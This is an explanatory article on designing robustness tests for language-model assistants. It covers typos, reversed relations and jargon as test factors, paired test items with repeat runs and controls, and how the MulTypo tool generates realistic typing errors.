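# Typos, reversed relations and jargon as test factors for language-model assistants

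## The test factors and the terms used to describe them

A language-model assistant is a computer program that takes a question or request in ordinary language and writes a reply. People use such assistants to look up rules, summarise documents and draft letters. Armed forces use them too. A senior defence official said that the Pentagon's own service, GenAI.mil, had more than 2 million users in one week (Graham, 2026).

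Users at work misspell words, shorten names and ask about a rule starting from whichever part they remember, but test questions are usually tidier. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026), a study of what input errors do inside a model, notes that developers often evaluate models on clean text, while working systems usually receive text with typing errors or badly scanned characters.

A tester can measure how much the mismatch matters by asking the same question twice, once cleanly and once with a single controlled change, and comparing the answers. *Advancing the Test Science of LLM-enabled Systems* (O'Brien, 2025), a survey for military testers in the ITEA Journal, lists changes that suit this method, including typos, questions that reverse a relation, and jargon.

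### How an assistant produces an answer

The core of the assistant is a large language model (LLM). The glossary of the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office describes LLMs as deep-learning systems pre-trained on extremely large collections of text, sometimes several terabytes. In pre-training, the model's only task is to predict the next piece of text from the pieces before it. It writes a reply the same way, repeatedly predicting the next piece and adding it to the text.

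A token is a sequence of characters that the model handles as a unit, often a whole short word and sometimes part of a longer one. The Chief Digital and AI Office gives a rule of thumb of 100 tokens to about 75 English words. Tokens matter to a tester because a small typo can change the token sequence more than its size suggests. For example, "Form" is a common word and may well be a single token, while "Fomr" is rare in print and will probably break into several. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that typos insert and delete tokens, so the Hamming distance, which counts only substituted tokens, does not cover them.

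A model that learned from public text has no access to an organisation's internal rules. Take an invented one:

> Travellers must submit Form T-12 to the Finance Office within 5 working days of return.

Assistants usually answer questions about such a rule through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system searches a document collection and the model answers from what the search found. The office loads its documents into a database. Many systems store each passage as an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When an employee types a question, the system converts it into an embedding too and finds the passages whose embeddings are closest. It then sends those passages to the model along with the question.

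Suppose the employee asks, "To which office must travellers submit Form T-12?" The search should find the rule, and the model should reply, "the Finance Office." A changed word can cause an error at either stage. The search can return the wrong passage, or the model can answer incorrectly even when given the right one. O'Brien assumes a RAG system throughout her survey and tells evaluators to obtain an architecture diagram before they plan anything, because each component and each connection between components can be a source of factors to test.

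### Robustness, factors and levels

An assistant is robust if it keeps giving the right answer when the question changes in ways that should not matter. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the US standards institute's risk framework, uses a looser definition from an international standard, under which a robust system can "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". By that definition, an assistant that correctly answers 60 per cent of clean questions and 60 per cent of misspelled ones is robust. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* sets a stricter test, in which the model must preserve *correct* behaviour under small changes that do not affect the meaning.

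NIST distinguishes robustness from accuracy and reliability. Accuracy is closeness to the true or accepted value. Reliability is the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. An assistant that wrongly sends every traveller to Human Resources, however the question is spelled, gives stable but inaccurate answers. If it names the right office on Monday and the wrong one on Tuesday in response to an identical question, it is unreliable.

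The tester has to decide which changes "should not matter". *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* states that a formal account of robustness must first define the class of admissible changes. The number of altered characters does not determine which changes belong in that class. "Fomr T-12" and "Form T-21" each swap two neighbouring characters of "Form T-12". A reader takes "Fomr" for a typo, but "T-21" may be the name of another form with a different destination. A synonym can replace every letter of a word without changing the meaning.

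The vocabulary for planning such tests comes from experimental design. O'Brien defines factors as variables that may affect the outcome of an experiment, and levels as the values those variables take. Levels can be quantities, such as an air temperature, or categories, such as a type of mission. She uses "condition" for a level described in words that a stakeholder can picture, such as "Arctic in winter" for −40°F. She notes that defence testers often use "level" and "condition" interchangeably, though the terms differ slightly in meaning.

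A factor is a property of a test question's wording that the tester varies on purpose. "Contains a typo" is a factor, and its levels might be "no typo", "typo in a stop word" and "typo in a key term". A stop word is a common function word such as "the" or "of", and a key term is a word needed to answer the question correctly. Testers can also use questions written by real users and tag each one afterwards with its properties. O'Brien recommends both approaches. Tagging shows which errors people make, but a user's misspelled question may also be longer or harder than others, and the tester then cannot tell which property lowered the score.

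Paired test items separate the effect of wording from the difficulty of the subject. The tester starts with a seed item, which is a clean question with a known answer, and writes a second version that differs in only one factor. This small, controlled change is called a perturbation. Since both questions rest on the same rule and ask about the same fact, the subject is equally difficult in both. A difference between the answers then points to either the change in wording or the ordinary variation that appears when anyone asks a model the same question again.

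### Why O'Brien wrote the survey

Karen O'Brien spent 20 years as an Army civilian and was a chief evaluator at the Army Evaluation Center before she moved to a defence contractor. In the abstract of a conference talk with the same title as the survey, she called the testing of language models "the wild west" compared with most scientific fields, where controlling test variables is settled practice.

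Her standard of comparison is the designed experiment. DOT&E's *Guidance on the use of Design of Experiments* (2010), a two-page memorandum from the Pentagon office that approves operational test plans, describes this as a test planned specifically to determine how one or more factors affect one or more measured responses. Subject-matter experts, including both operators and engineers, are to decide the questions, factors and levels at the outset. The plan must cover the factors broadly across their levels and state its statistical power and confidence so that decision-makers can judge how much testing is enough.

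Academic and industrial testers mostly use benchmarks, which are prepared sets of questions with a scoring method. O'Brien grants that benchmarks are useful for comparing models reproducibly, but objects that they often fail to predict how a system will perform on its users' own tasks. Their questions also leak into training data, which inflates the scores. An overall benchmark score does not separate the effect of a misspelling from the effect of a hard question unless someone has built that comparison into the set.

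Evaluators had a general duty to design experiments, but official procedure gave them little guidance on which factors to include when testing a language-model assistant. O'Brien cites the Pentagon's 2024 test manuals as restating the demand for scientific test design. One of them, Manual 5000.101 on AI-enabled systems, excludes generative AI, though DoD (2024) promised to update the manual once test procedures for such systems matured. The Office of Developmental Test, Evaluation and Assessment's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* likewise describes the necessary methods and tools as still emerging.

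O'Brien sorts possible factors by whether they arise in the users, the tasks, the documents, the system or the answers. She discusses the tasks and the system only in prose, and gives tables of suggested factors for the users, their prompts, the documents, the document collection as a whole and the answers. She invites readers to tailor each table and calls the whole "just a starting point". Although the survey's subtitle refers to the factors and conditions "that matter most", she reports no experiments of her own and gives no effect sizes or ranking. A factor's inclusion in a table is therefore a reason to test it, but doesn't show that it does damage. She also warns that even a simple RAG system yields more factors than anyone can test, so the evaluator has to choose among them.

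### Typos, reversal forms and jargon in O'Brien's table

The table of prompt factors has eight rows. Five concern matters such as whether the prompt requires reasoning, rests on a mistaken fact or contains several instructions. The other three change how a user words a question and appear below with O'Brien's levels in full. The examples all start from the seed item "To which office must travellers submit Form T-12?"

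| Factor | Levels that O'Brien suggests | Changed question |
|---|---|---|
| Contains a typo | Number of typos × word criticality (random, stop word, key term) × typo type (atomic, linguistic, phonetic, keyboard flub, autocorrect, random, other) | To which office must travellers submit Fomr T-12? |
| Contains a reversal form | A → B against A ← B | Which form must travellers submit to the Finance Office? |
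| Uses jargon | Niche definition, synonym, contextual synonym, acronym | To which office must travellers submit the travel form? |

The multiplication signs in the typo row mean that a tester can combine every value of one property with every value of the others. Word criticality is how much the answer depends on the word with the typo. With three values for criticality and seven for type, there are 21 combinations for each number of typos. A test with one, two and three typos therefore has 63 combinations, and applying them all to 30 seed items would produce 1,890 changed questions.

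The categories also overlap. A word picked at random may be a stop word or a key term, because "random" describes how the tester chose the word, while the other two values describe the word itself. O'Brien does not define the seven types. "Phonetic" and "keyboard flub" are mostly clear from their names, but two testers would need definitions of "atomic" and "linguistic" to produce the same items.

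*Brittlebench* (2026), a study of how sensitive models are to the wording of prompts, provides evidence for including typos in the table. It found that typos and spacing changes consistently lowered accuracy, by several points even for the largest models tested. Claude Opus 4.5, a commercial model, lost about as much accuracy as models whose weights are public. These results are averages over benchmark questions and do not show how well an office assistant with a search stage would handle typos.

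"Reversal" in the table means reversing a relation between two things, not the letters of a word or the words of a sentence. The rule about Form T-12 links a form to an office. The seed item names the form, and the answer is the office (A → B). Its partner names the office, and the answer is the form (A ← B). Together they make a reversal pair, and both questions are in ordinary, correctly spelled English.

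O'Brien includes reversed relations as a factor because of the "reversal curse", the failure of a model trained on "A is B" to answer from B to A. The two questions have different correct answers, "the Finance Office" and "Form T-12", so the tester has to check each against the rule. O'Brien also warns that the reversed question may have more than one correct answer. For example, the Finance Office might also receive expense claims and advance requests from travellers. Adding "within 5 working days of return" to the question would narrow the choice, but it would also be a second change to the wording.

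The jargon row covers several ways in which an insider's words can differ from an outsider's:

- A niche definition gives a familiar word a special meaning inside one field or organisation. The office might define "working day" so as to leave out its own closure days.
- A synonym is another established name for the same thing, as when staff call the Finance Office "Accounts".
- An acronym shortens a name to its initials, here "FO".
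- A contextual synonym stands for another term only in a particular setting. O'Brien's example is "a reg", which is short for "a regulation" but which people also use for a law, a policy, a memo or other guidance.

"The travel form" in the table is a contextual synonym. It identifies Form T-12 only if the office has no other travel form. If there are others, an assistant may do best to ask which one the employee means.

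O'Brien tells testers to construct pairs for typos and for reversal forms. Her jargon row has no such instruction, so an evaluator who wants a paired comparison has to supply the plain-language version. *Brittlebench* offers only limited guidance on the effect of jargon. Paraphrases written by a language model did little harm in that study and occasionally improved the results, but such paraphrases usually stay within common English. To interpret "FO" or "the travel form" correctly, an assistant needs information about one particular office, which might not be in its training data or document collection.

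## How to build a pair of test items

O’Brien asks for pairs of test items without setting out how to construct them. Writing two versions of a question is the easy part. To interpret the answers, the tester also has to know which answer is correct, what should happen to it when the wording changes, and how often the assistant's answer varies when the wording stays the same. The procedure has five steps:

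1. Choose a seed item whose answer is certain and which the assistant already answers correctly.
2. Change one factor, such as the spelling of one word, and leave the rest of the question alone.
3. Before running anything, write down the expected relation, which is what should hold between the two answers: the same answer, a different answer, or a request for clarification.
4. Have a person or a second model confirm that the change affected the meaning as intended, which for a typo means not at all.
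5. Add a repeat run, in which the assistant receives the identical seed question again, and a control item, a changed version whose meaning really differs, so that an unchanged answer is wrong.

### Where expected relations come from

Software testers use metamorphic testing, which compares two of a program's outputs, when nobody can easily tell whether a single output is right. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) dates the method's introduction to 1998. Someone testing a routine that squares numbers, for example, may not know the square of 48,617 but does know that −48,617 must give the same result. If the two results differ, the routine has a fault.

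A metamorphic relation links a condition on the inputs to a condition on the outputs:

> Rᵢ(x₁, x₂) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), f(x₂))

Let f be the system under test, x₁ the seed item and x₂ its changed version. For a typo pair, the input relation Rᵢ might be "x₂ is x₁ with one word misspelled and the meaning intact", and the output relation Rₒ might be "f(x₁) and f(x₂) state the same fact". The tester has found a fault only if the input relation is true and the output relation is false. If the edit accidentally changed the meaning, the input relation is false, and a different answer is not evidence of a fault in the assistant.

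Cho and colleagues searched 1,024 papers and found 44 that defined relations of this kind for language tasks. They collected 191 relations covering 24 tasks. The most common output relation is "same answer", followed by "different answer". Several entries match the factors in O'Brien's table. For question answering, misspelling a word, hitting a neighbouring key or replacing a name with its abbreviation should leave the answer unchanged. Swapping "before" and "after", or replacing the first adjective with its opposite, should change it.

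Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, had earlier adapted the method in CheckList, a procedure and software tool for testing language models from the outside. Its invariance test makes a change that should not affect the output, such as turning "no thanks" into "no thakns" in a message to an airline. Its directional expectation test makes a change that should move the output in a known direction. For example, a model should not rate such a message as more positive after "You are lame." is added. Its minimum functionality test is a simple question with a known answer. In these terms, a seed item is a minimum functionality test, its misspelled version is an invariance test, and its control item is a directional expectation test.

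CheckList's results show why a tester needs more than one of these. Ribeiro and colleagues tested BERT and RoBERTa, two small models trained to judge whether two questions ask the same thing. Both scored about 91 per cent on the standard test set. Swapping two neighbouring letters in a question changed BERT's answer in 18.2 per cent of cases and RoBERTa's in 12.0 per cent. On pairs such as "Is it unhealthy to eat after 10pm?" and "Is it unhealthy to eat before 10pm?", BERT wrongly treated 98.0 per cent as duplicates, and RoBERTa 34.4 per cent. Modern assistants are far more capable, but a typo test can mislead in the same way, because a model that barely distinguishes "before" from "after" can look stable when someone misspells one of them.

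Office questions sometimes call for the third relation, a request for clarification. If the tester replaces "Form T-12" with "the travel form", the assistant should ask which form is meant when the office has several travel forms, but its answer should stay the same when there is only one. The tester therefore has to use the documents to settle the relation for each item, and record it before seeing any answers. A tester who has already seen the answers can too easily find a reason to accept whatever the assistant wrote.

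### Choosing the seed item

The rule about Form T-12 supports a seed item with a certain answer:

> Does a traveller meet the deadline by submitting Form T-12 within 5 working days?

A seed question should have a clear answer, such as "yes", that anyone can check against one sentence. "What should I do after a trip?" would make a poor seed because many different replies would be reasonable, and two good replies could look like a disagreement. Cho and colleagues ran into this problem when they asked models how two people or things in a text were related. Charles II was both the son and a successor of Charles I, so a model that answers "son" once and "successor" the next time is right both times, but their automatic comparison flagged such cases as faults.

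Metamorphic testing does not strictly require a known answer, which makes it attractive where labelled data are scarce. But without one, the tester cannot tell whether a stable answer is correct. Cho and colleagues measured how often this matters by running their relations on datasets with labelled answers. In about 27 per cent of their test groups, the expected relation held even though the model answered the original question incorrectly.

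When a pair starts from a question that the assistant answers correctly, a matching answer to the second item is also correct. Choosing questions this way also saves effort, because a typo cannot make an answer visibly worse if it was already wrong. However, it introduces a bias, because the assistant will have answered some of the chosen questions correctly by luck.

Suppose an assistant has an 80 per cent chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly on any attempt. If the tester keeps as seeds only the questions the assistant answers correctly in a single screening run, about 80 will remain, with a score of 100 per cent. The tester then misspells a word in each seed. Even if the typos have no effect, the assistant will answer only about 64 of the 80 correctly, so the score will drop to 80 per cent.

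To fix this, the tester uses the screening run only to select seeds, then discards its results and runs each seed again alongside its changed version. In the example, the seeds would also score about 80 per cent on the fresh run, and the apparent effect would vanish. Screening on several runs removes more of the seeds that passed by luck, but the fresh run is still necessary.

Filtering has two other costs. It leaves the easier questions, so the result may not carry over to the ones that employees find hard. It also hides most cases in which a change of wording helps. Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *FLUKE*, a framework for testing models with small edits, took the other route. They drew seeds at random from existing test sets, whether or not the models answered them correctly, and counted changes in both directions. Their score for a set of N pairs is

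> U = (100 / N) × Σ |mᵢ − oᵢ|

where oᵢ is 1 if the model answers the original question correctly and 0 if it does not, and mᵢ records the same for the modified question. Their reasoning is that a model which gets a question right only after someone rewords it is still depending on the wording. The score therefore measures instability and not harm. If typos turn six right answers wrong and four wrong answers right in 100 pairs, U is 10, while accuracy falls by only two points. A tester who needs to know about harm should report the two counts separately.

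An evaluator can build most of the test from seed questions that the assistant answers reliably, add a smaller group that it sometimes or always gets wrong, and report the two groups separately. The evaluator should also state how many candidate questions the screening removed. To compare two assistants, the evaluator should use the same seeds for both and avoid selecting them based on only one assistant's answers. Questions chosen because one assistant answers them correctly are easier for that assistant, which gives it an advantage on the changed versions too.

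### Changing one factor and checking the change

A person can write the changed versions by hand, and a program can generate typos in bulk. For edits that must keep the sentence grammatical, such as replacing a word with a synonym, researchers increasingly ask a language model to write the new version. Otmakhova and colleagues used GPT-4o for all their edits, which range from misspellings to negation and Singaporean English. They wrote one prompt template for each kind of edit and produced about 100 modified items per kind in each task.

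A language model asked to make one change to a text may make several. To catch this, the FLUKE researchers computed the Levenshtein distance between the original and the new text, which is the minimum number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other. They discarded any version that had changed more than expected. This filter enforces the "one factor only" rule with little computation, but it does not measure changes in meaning. Changing "within" to "wihtin" is only a typo, while changing "T-12" to "T-21" produces a different identifier, yet both have a distance of 2.

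For the four tasks in which a model chooses or marks labels, the researchers recruited workers on Prolific, an online platform for paid studies, to check the meaning of the edited items. They ran two rounds with four people per item. In the first round, the workers saw both versions and judged whether the edit followed the instruction and still read fluently. For most kinds of edit, 70 to 90 per cent passed. Casual style had the highest pass rate, at 93 per cent, and edits that added prefixes or suffixes had the lowest, at 50 per cent. In the category that includes synonyms, 75 per cent passed, so a quarter of the model's attempts at an apparently simple job were unusable.

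In the next round, workers did the task themselves on the modified text, without seeing the original's answer. The researchers updated the answer key if the workers' answer differed from the original one, and dropped the item if the workers could not decide. An office tester can copy this by giving a colleague the rule and the changed question, but not the seed or its answer, and having the colleague reply from the rule alone. If the colleague answers "yes" to the misspelled question about the deadline, the typo has not changed the meaning. If the colleague hesitates, the item needs rewriting.

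For mathematics problems and instruction-following tasks the researchers did the checking themselves. Their decisions show how small edits can go three ways:

- One problem describes a class of 12 boys and 12 girls, in which a third of the girls and a quarter of the boys are on a school team, and asks how many pupils are not. Adding "not" to the premise changes the answer from 17 to 7. The researchers kept the item and changed the key.
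- Another asks for the number of blue birds in some trees. The model replaced one "blue" with the invented word "sprat". Nobody can tell whether sprat birds are blue, so the researchers rejected it.
- A third asks for a text without capital letters. The model added "or punctuation", which is fluent and follows the editing instruction but makes the task harder. The researchers rejected that too.

In the blind round, negation changed the correct label in 53 per cent of the movie-review items, 41 per cent of the items about contradictions in dialogue and 49 per cent of those about what a pronoun refers to. Adding a "not" left the right answer unchanged about half the time, so a tester cannot assume that a drastic-looking edit makes a control item. The edit has to change a word on which the answer depends. For example, the question "To which office must travellers submit Form T-12 within 5 working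 days?" still has the answer "the Finance Office" if "after" replaces "within".

Skipping the check can lead to many false alarms. Cho and colleagues used an open model, Hermes 2, for their more complex edits and did not formally validate its work. Of the 967 reported faults they examined, only 62 per cent were real. Faulty edits were the most common cause of the false alarms. In a question about the capital of Chile, for example, a misspelling step turned "capital" into "apitpul", which few readers would recognise.

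Checking with a second model costs less than using a person, and the model can at least screen out versions that are obviously different questions. But it may silently repair a damaged word from context and then approve it. "Apitpul", for example, is easy to restore once the rest of the question mentions Chile. A person should therefore look at a sample of the approved items and at every pair in which the assistant's answers break the expected relation. Doubtful cases may need more than one person, since the FLUKE workers often disagreed about whether an edit was valid.

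The model that writes the edits should preferably not be the one under test. GPT-4o had both roles in FLUKE, and Otmakhova and colleagues checked whether this had favoured it. They found no clear relation between how well it produced a kind of edit and how well it handled that kind when tested, but a comparison across fewer than twenty kinds of edit could miss a modest advantage. Using a different model is usually easy and removes this doubt.

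### Adding a repeat run

Many assistants choose among likely next tokens partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. One of the relations that Cho and colleagues tested leaves the input unchanged. Across three models and four tasks, about 10 per cent of these unchanged pairs failed the test, compared with 20 per cent of pairs with misspelled words and 21 per cent of pairs with keyboard mistakes. A tester who ran only the misspelled pairs would have blamed typos for the failures, though perhaps half would have occurred anyway. These rates are only roughly comparable, because the misspelling tests included more variants of each input, and some failures occurred because the automatic comparison mistook equivalent answers for different ones.

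Cho and colleagues also reran each of the 99,099 failed test groups nine times. Of these, 28 per cent failed in all ten runs and 62 per cent in at least six. They conclude that inconsistency between runs is not a major concern. That is fair for their overall rates but less so for a single item, since nearly four in ten of the reported failures occurred in half the runs or fewer. They reran only the failures, so they don't show how many of the groups that passed would have failed in another run.

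A repeat run must differ from the original only by chance. The tester keeps the model version, settings and document collection the same, and opens a new session each time so that the earlier answer is not part of the model's input. O'Brien likewise advises testers to hold the system fixed during a test and to repeat the whole experiment after an update.

Answers from repeat runs can differ in wording and still be consistent. O'Brien rates consistency separately from acceptability and accepts variation as long as the system does not alternate between acceptable and unacceptable answers. For example, "Yes" and "Yes, the limit is 5 working days" are consistent. If the system answers the same question "Yes" on one run and "No" on another, a typo pair built on that seed needs many runs before it can show any effect of the typo. The statistical analysis determines how many.

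### Why a pair also needs a control item

An assistant can pass every typo pair by working out what the user meant despite the typo, or by giving a familiar answer while paying little attention to the details of the question. Both leave the answer unchanged, so typo pairs alone cannot distinguish them.

Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, tried to separate them with programming tasks. They took 50 problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises with automatic tests, and edited each description up to ten times, with each edit building on the one before. The experiment had three conditions:

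- In the deletion condition they removed a tenth of the tokens at each step.
- In the jargon condition Claude Sonnet 4 replaced one ordinary word with an obscure technical term.
- In the word-flip condition the same model changed a single word so as to alter the task, for example "max" to "min".

The researchers ran each condition with the original function name and again with the name masked by a neutral word, because a descriptive name can reveal the task even when the description is damaged. Six models produced 11,853 programs. Only three of the models were tested in the deletion condition, and the three "reasoning" models were tested only with masked names.

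The researchers ran every program against the tests for the original problem, so a program that passed had solved the original task, even if the edited description asked for something else. The models failed about 8 to 15 per cent of the problems when given the unedited descriptions.

| Condition | Passed the original tests, function name kept | Passed the original tests, function name masked |
|---|---|---|
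| Deletion | 85% | 65% |
| Jargon | 56% | 46% |
| Word flip | 46% | 34% |

The 85 per cent in the deletion row may overstate the models' robustness. In nearly half the word-flip cases, where someone had changed a word to change the task, the models still wrote a program that solved the old one. Ismailov and Asanova infer that models fall back on memorised solutions and treat both harmless and important edits as noise.

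The data don't fully support this conclusion. LeetCode problems and their solutions are public, so the models may well have seen many of them in training. Recall would explain why they could write the right program from a fragment, but so would inference, because the remaining words, the function name and the form of the inputs may be enough for a competent programmer to work out the task. Masking the name lowered scores by 20 points in the deletion condition, so the name was useful, but both explanations predict that. To tell them apart, someone would have to repeat the deletions on new problems that no model could have memorised.

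The amount of deletion is also unclear. Ismailov and Asanova write that models passed with 90 per cent of the prompt deleted, but their method section describes removing 10 per cent of the *remaining* tokens at each step. Ten such steps would delete about 65 per cent of the text and leave about 35 per cent (0.9¹⁰), which is much easier to work from than 10 per cent.

They also did not settle on an expected relation for deletion. They introduce it as harmless noise that a model should ignore or ask about, but later present the high pass rate as a fault because the models should have failed. Both views are defensible, but a tester has to choose one beforehand, because the choice determines whether the 85 per cent pass rate counts as a success or a failure. The instruction to return Python code also left the models no room to ask for clarification.

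The jargon condition's name is misleading, because the prompt asked Claude for an exam question that looks similar but "will not pass the same test cases", not for another word with the same meaning. The edits were meant to be control items, but nobody checked that they were. In one problem the task is to count the unbroken stretches of "non-space characters" in a text. Claude changed "characters" to "scalars", "glyphs", "graphemes", "phonemes" and "morphemes". All six models kept splitting the text at its spaces, and the researchers count this as a failure to adapt. Yet the number of stretches between spaces is the same whether they are made of characters or graphemes. With "phonemes", which are units of sound, it is hard to say what the question means. The 56 per cent in the jargon row thus mixes models that ignored a real change with models that sensibly ignored a meaningless one. It does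 not measure how an assistant copes with an office's own vocabulary.

Grading on the original tests causes a similar problem in the word-flip row. Ismailov and Asanova report that 54 per cent of the programs adapted to the flip, but this figure is the share that failed the old tests. A program can fail those tests because it solves the new task or because it is wrong. Since the models failed some problems before any edit, part of the 54 per cent must be plain error. Some flipped tasks may also have had correct answers that still passed the old tests, so the figure could miss programs that did adapt. Writing a new answer key for each control item would solve both problems, and the researchers recommend this for future work.

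FLUKE did this for its mathematics problems, and its results are stronger evidence for the general point. After the researchers corrected the answer key by hand, negation gave an average U of 12.8 across five models, against 0.8 for misspellings. GPT-5, the most stable of the five, scored 7 for negation and 1 for spelling. With about 100 items behind each figure, a difference of one or two points means little, but the gap between negation and misspelling is much larger. The researchers describe models that continue to solve the original problem after a premise has changed, and they too suspect memorisation, since this set of school problems is also public. Newer models have since replaced all of those tested and may have lower rates, but a tester can only find out by including controls.

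Using an invented or internal rule reduces the memorisation problem because the rule is absent from public text, but the test still needs a control. Finance offices commonly handle travel claims, and a form submitted within a stated period is usually on time, so an assistant could get both answers right from general expectations without using the rule.

### A complete set for the T-12 rule

In the set below, the typo and the control both change the same word, "within", so a difference in results between those two items cannot come from the edit's position in the question.

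| Item | Question | Correct answer | Expected relation to the seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | Does a traveller meet the deadline by submitting Form T-12 within 5 working days? | Yes | |
| Repeat run | Does a traveller meet the deadline by submitting Form T-12 within 5 working days? | Yes | Same answer |
| Typo | Does a traveller meet the deadline by submitting Form T-12 wihtin 5 working days? | Yes | Same answer |
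| Control | Does a traveller meet the deadline by submitting Form T-12 after 5 working days? | No | Different answer |

"Wihtin" is not a word, and "within" is the word that best fits its place, so a colleague reading the question blind should answer "yes". "After" is spelled correctly but reverses the answer, because a form that arrives after the 5 working days is late. A mistyped number would be a poor choice for the harmless typo, because "6" in place of "5" changes the period without looking like an error.

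If the assistant answers yes, yes, yes and no, all the expected relations hold. If it answers yes all four times, it fails, even though the typo pair alone would have passed. It has overlooked the one word that decides the question, so its correct answer to the misspelled version is no evidence that it read "wihtin" as "within". If it answers "no" only to the misspelled version and the control, the typo probably caused the error, and the tester can confirm this with further runs of the seed and the typo version. If the seed and its repeat get different answers, the tester cannot attribute any single difference in the set to the wording.

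Yes-or-no questions make the relations easy to state but are easy to guess. An assistant that answered at random would match all four correct answers in one of every sixteen sets on average. The tester should therefore build sets from many rules and include questions that require a specific fact, such as the name of the office. Each of these questions needs its own control. For the office question, the control must change the form or the task to one that a different office handles, and the document collection must contain the rule that assigns it to that office.

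## Types of typo and how to generate them

A user might swap two letters in "within", hit a neighbouring key, spell a word as it sounds, or let a phone's autocorrect insert the wrong word. A tester who uses only swapped letters learns little about how an assistant handles the other errors. O'Brien leaves seven types undefined, so the table gives a possible reading of each, using the T-12 question.

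| Type | Reading | Changed question |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic | One edit that cannot be split into smaller ones | To which offce must travellers submit Form T-12? |
| Linguistic | A misapplied rule of the language | To which office must travellers submitt Form T-12? |
| Phonetic | Spelling by sound | To which offiss must travellers submit Form T-12? |
| Keyboard flub | A slip to a neighbouring key | To which offive must travellers submit Form T-12? |
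| Autocorrect | Software inserts a real but wrong word | To which office must travellers summit Form T-12? |
| Random | An arbitrary character in an arbitrary place | To which office must travzllers submit Form T-12? |
| Other | Anything else, here a lost space | To which office must travellers submitForm T-12? |

Except for "phonetic", "keyboard flub" and "autocorrect", these readings are interpretations. "Atomic" could also mean an error confined to one word. "Linguistic" could cover errors in grammar ("must traveller submits") as well as in spelling rules, as in the example, where the user has carried over the double "t" of "submitted". "Random" could mean an edit with no human cause, as in the table, or an instruction to pick one of the other types at random.

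The types also overlap. "Offive" is both a keyboard flub and an atomic typo, because the first term describes the cause of the error and the second its size. A tester can avoid counting it twice by recording the edit and the cause separately. The tester would then record "offive" as one replacement caused by a neighbouring key, and "offiss" as two replacements caused by spelling from sound.

### The four character edits and autocorrect

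Researchers usually build typos from four edits to the characters of a word. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, take them from earlier work on typing errors:

- Replacement puts one character in place of another, usually one from a neighbouring key ("offive").
- Insertion adds a character, as when a finger catches two keys at once ("officve").
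- Deletion drops a character ("offce").
- Transposition swaps two adjacent characters, often ones that different hands type ("offcie").

A program that picks replacement letters at random can change one letter of "office" in 150 ways, since each of the six letters has 25 alternatives. Only 12 of these use the key immediately to the left or right of the correct one, so most random replacements are errors a typist would seldom make.

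Most of these edits produce a string that is not a word, so a spelling checker can find the error by looking in a dictionary. It misses autocorrect errors, because autocorrect produces dictionary words. If a user types "sumit" and the phone changes it to "summit", only the rest of the sentence shows that the user meant "submit". The tokenizer is also unlikely to split "summit" into the unusual tokens that often mark a misspelling, so the model has one less sign of the error.

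Sometimes the sentence does not reveal the intended word either. Suppose the user means "office" but types "officr", and the phone changes it to "officer". "To which officer must travellers submit Form T-12?" is a sensible question, so nothing in it suggests a typo. The rule names no officer, so the assistant might reasonably say so or ask what the user means. The tester should not include this item among the harmless typos, where the expected relation is "same answer".

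### How MulTypo generates typos

A tester can write a dozen typos by hand, but hundreds of items call for a program. Zhao and colleagues, at LMU Munich, released one called MulTypo as a Python package. It imitates human typing errors in 12 languages, using the keyboard layout of each. Zhao and colleagues published the final version of their study in July 2026. The program works as follows:

1. **Number of typos.** The tester supplies a typo rate τ between 0 and 1. For a text of n words, the program rounds τ × n to the nearest whole number.
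2. **Word.** The program picks a word with a probability proportional to the square root of its length, because longer words attract more typos. It skips one-character words and any word that contains an entry from a protected list of numbers, whether in digits or in words.
3. **Edit.** Insertion has a probability of 15.25 per cent, and replacement, deletion and transposition have 28.25 per cent each. The lower figure follows an earlier study of keystroke logs, in which insertions were less common.
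4. **Position.** The first character has a weight of 0, so it never changes. The second has a weight of 0.1 and the last 0.2, with even steps in between, because people make few errors at the start of a word.
5. **Change.** Replacement and insertion use the keys immediately to the left and right on the same row. Transposition requires two characters that different hands type under the standard ten-finger method.
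6. **Check.** If an edit is invalid or leaves the word unchanged, the program tries another edit on the same word. This also stops one edit from undoing an earlier one.
7. **Repeat.** The program halves the weight of the word it has just changed, so that typos spread across the text. It continues until it reaches the required number or runs out of attempts.

In symbols, the probability of choosing word wᵢ, with |wᵢ| characters, is

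> P(wᵢ) = √|wᵢ| / Σⱼ √|wⱼ|

The T-12 question has eight words, so a rate of 10 per cent gives 0.8, which rounds to one typo. The program skips "T-12" because it contains digits. Among the other seven words, "travellers" has a 20 per cent chance of being changed and "To" has a 9 per cent chance. "Travellers" is five times as long as "To" but only about 2.2 times as likely to be changed.

Suppose the program chooses to replace a letter in "office". The five letters after the "o" have weights of 0.1, 0.125, 0.15, 0.175 and 0.2, which add up to 0.75. The "c" has a 23 per cent chance (0.175 / 0.75) of being selected, and if it is, it becomes "x" or "v". If the edit is a transposition, the program only swaps neighbouring letters typed by different hands, so it can produce "offcie" but not "offiec", because the right hand types "i" and the left types "c" and "e". The program can also swap a word's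 last letter with the space after it, which turns "office must" into "offic emust".

On questions this short, changing the typo rate may not change the number of typos. In the T-12 question, a rate of 5 per cent produces no typos, while 10 and 15 per cent both produce one. For an office test, it is simpler to set the number of typos directly.

Zhao and colleagues concede that protecting numbers makes the errors slightly less realistic, but they do it so that a lower score reflects typos and not altered values. This suits the T-12 rule, because its form number and deadline must stay intact. An office whose forms have names such as "Form TA" would need to protect those names too.

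The output still needs the blind check from the previous section, because MulTypo can produce real words by accident. For example, "Form" can become "From" by a swap or "Firm" by a slip to the next key. The program imitates only physical keyboards, not touchscreens, and doesn't generate phonetic, linguistic or autocorrect errors. A tester has to prepare those separately, for instance from lists of sound-alike spellings and of real words that resemble the intended ones. MulTypo also selects words by length, regardless of how much the answer depends on them.

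### Do the typos look natural?

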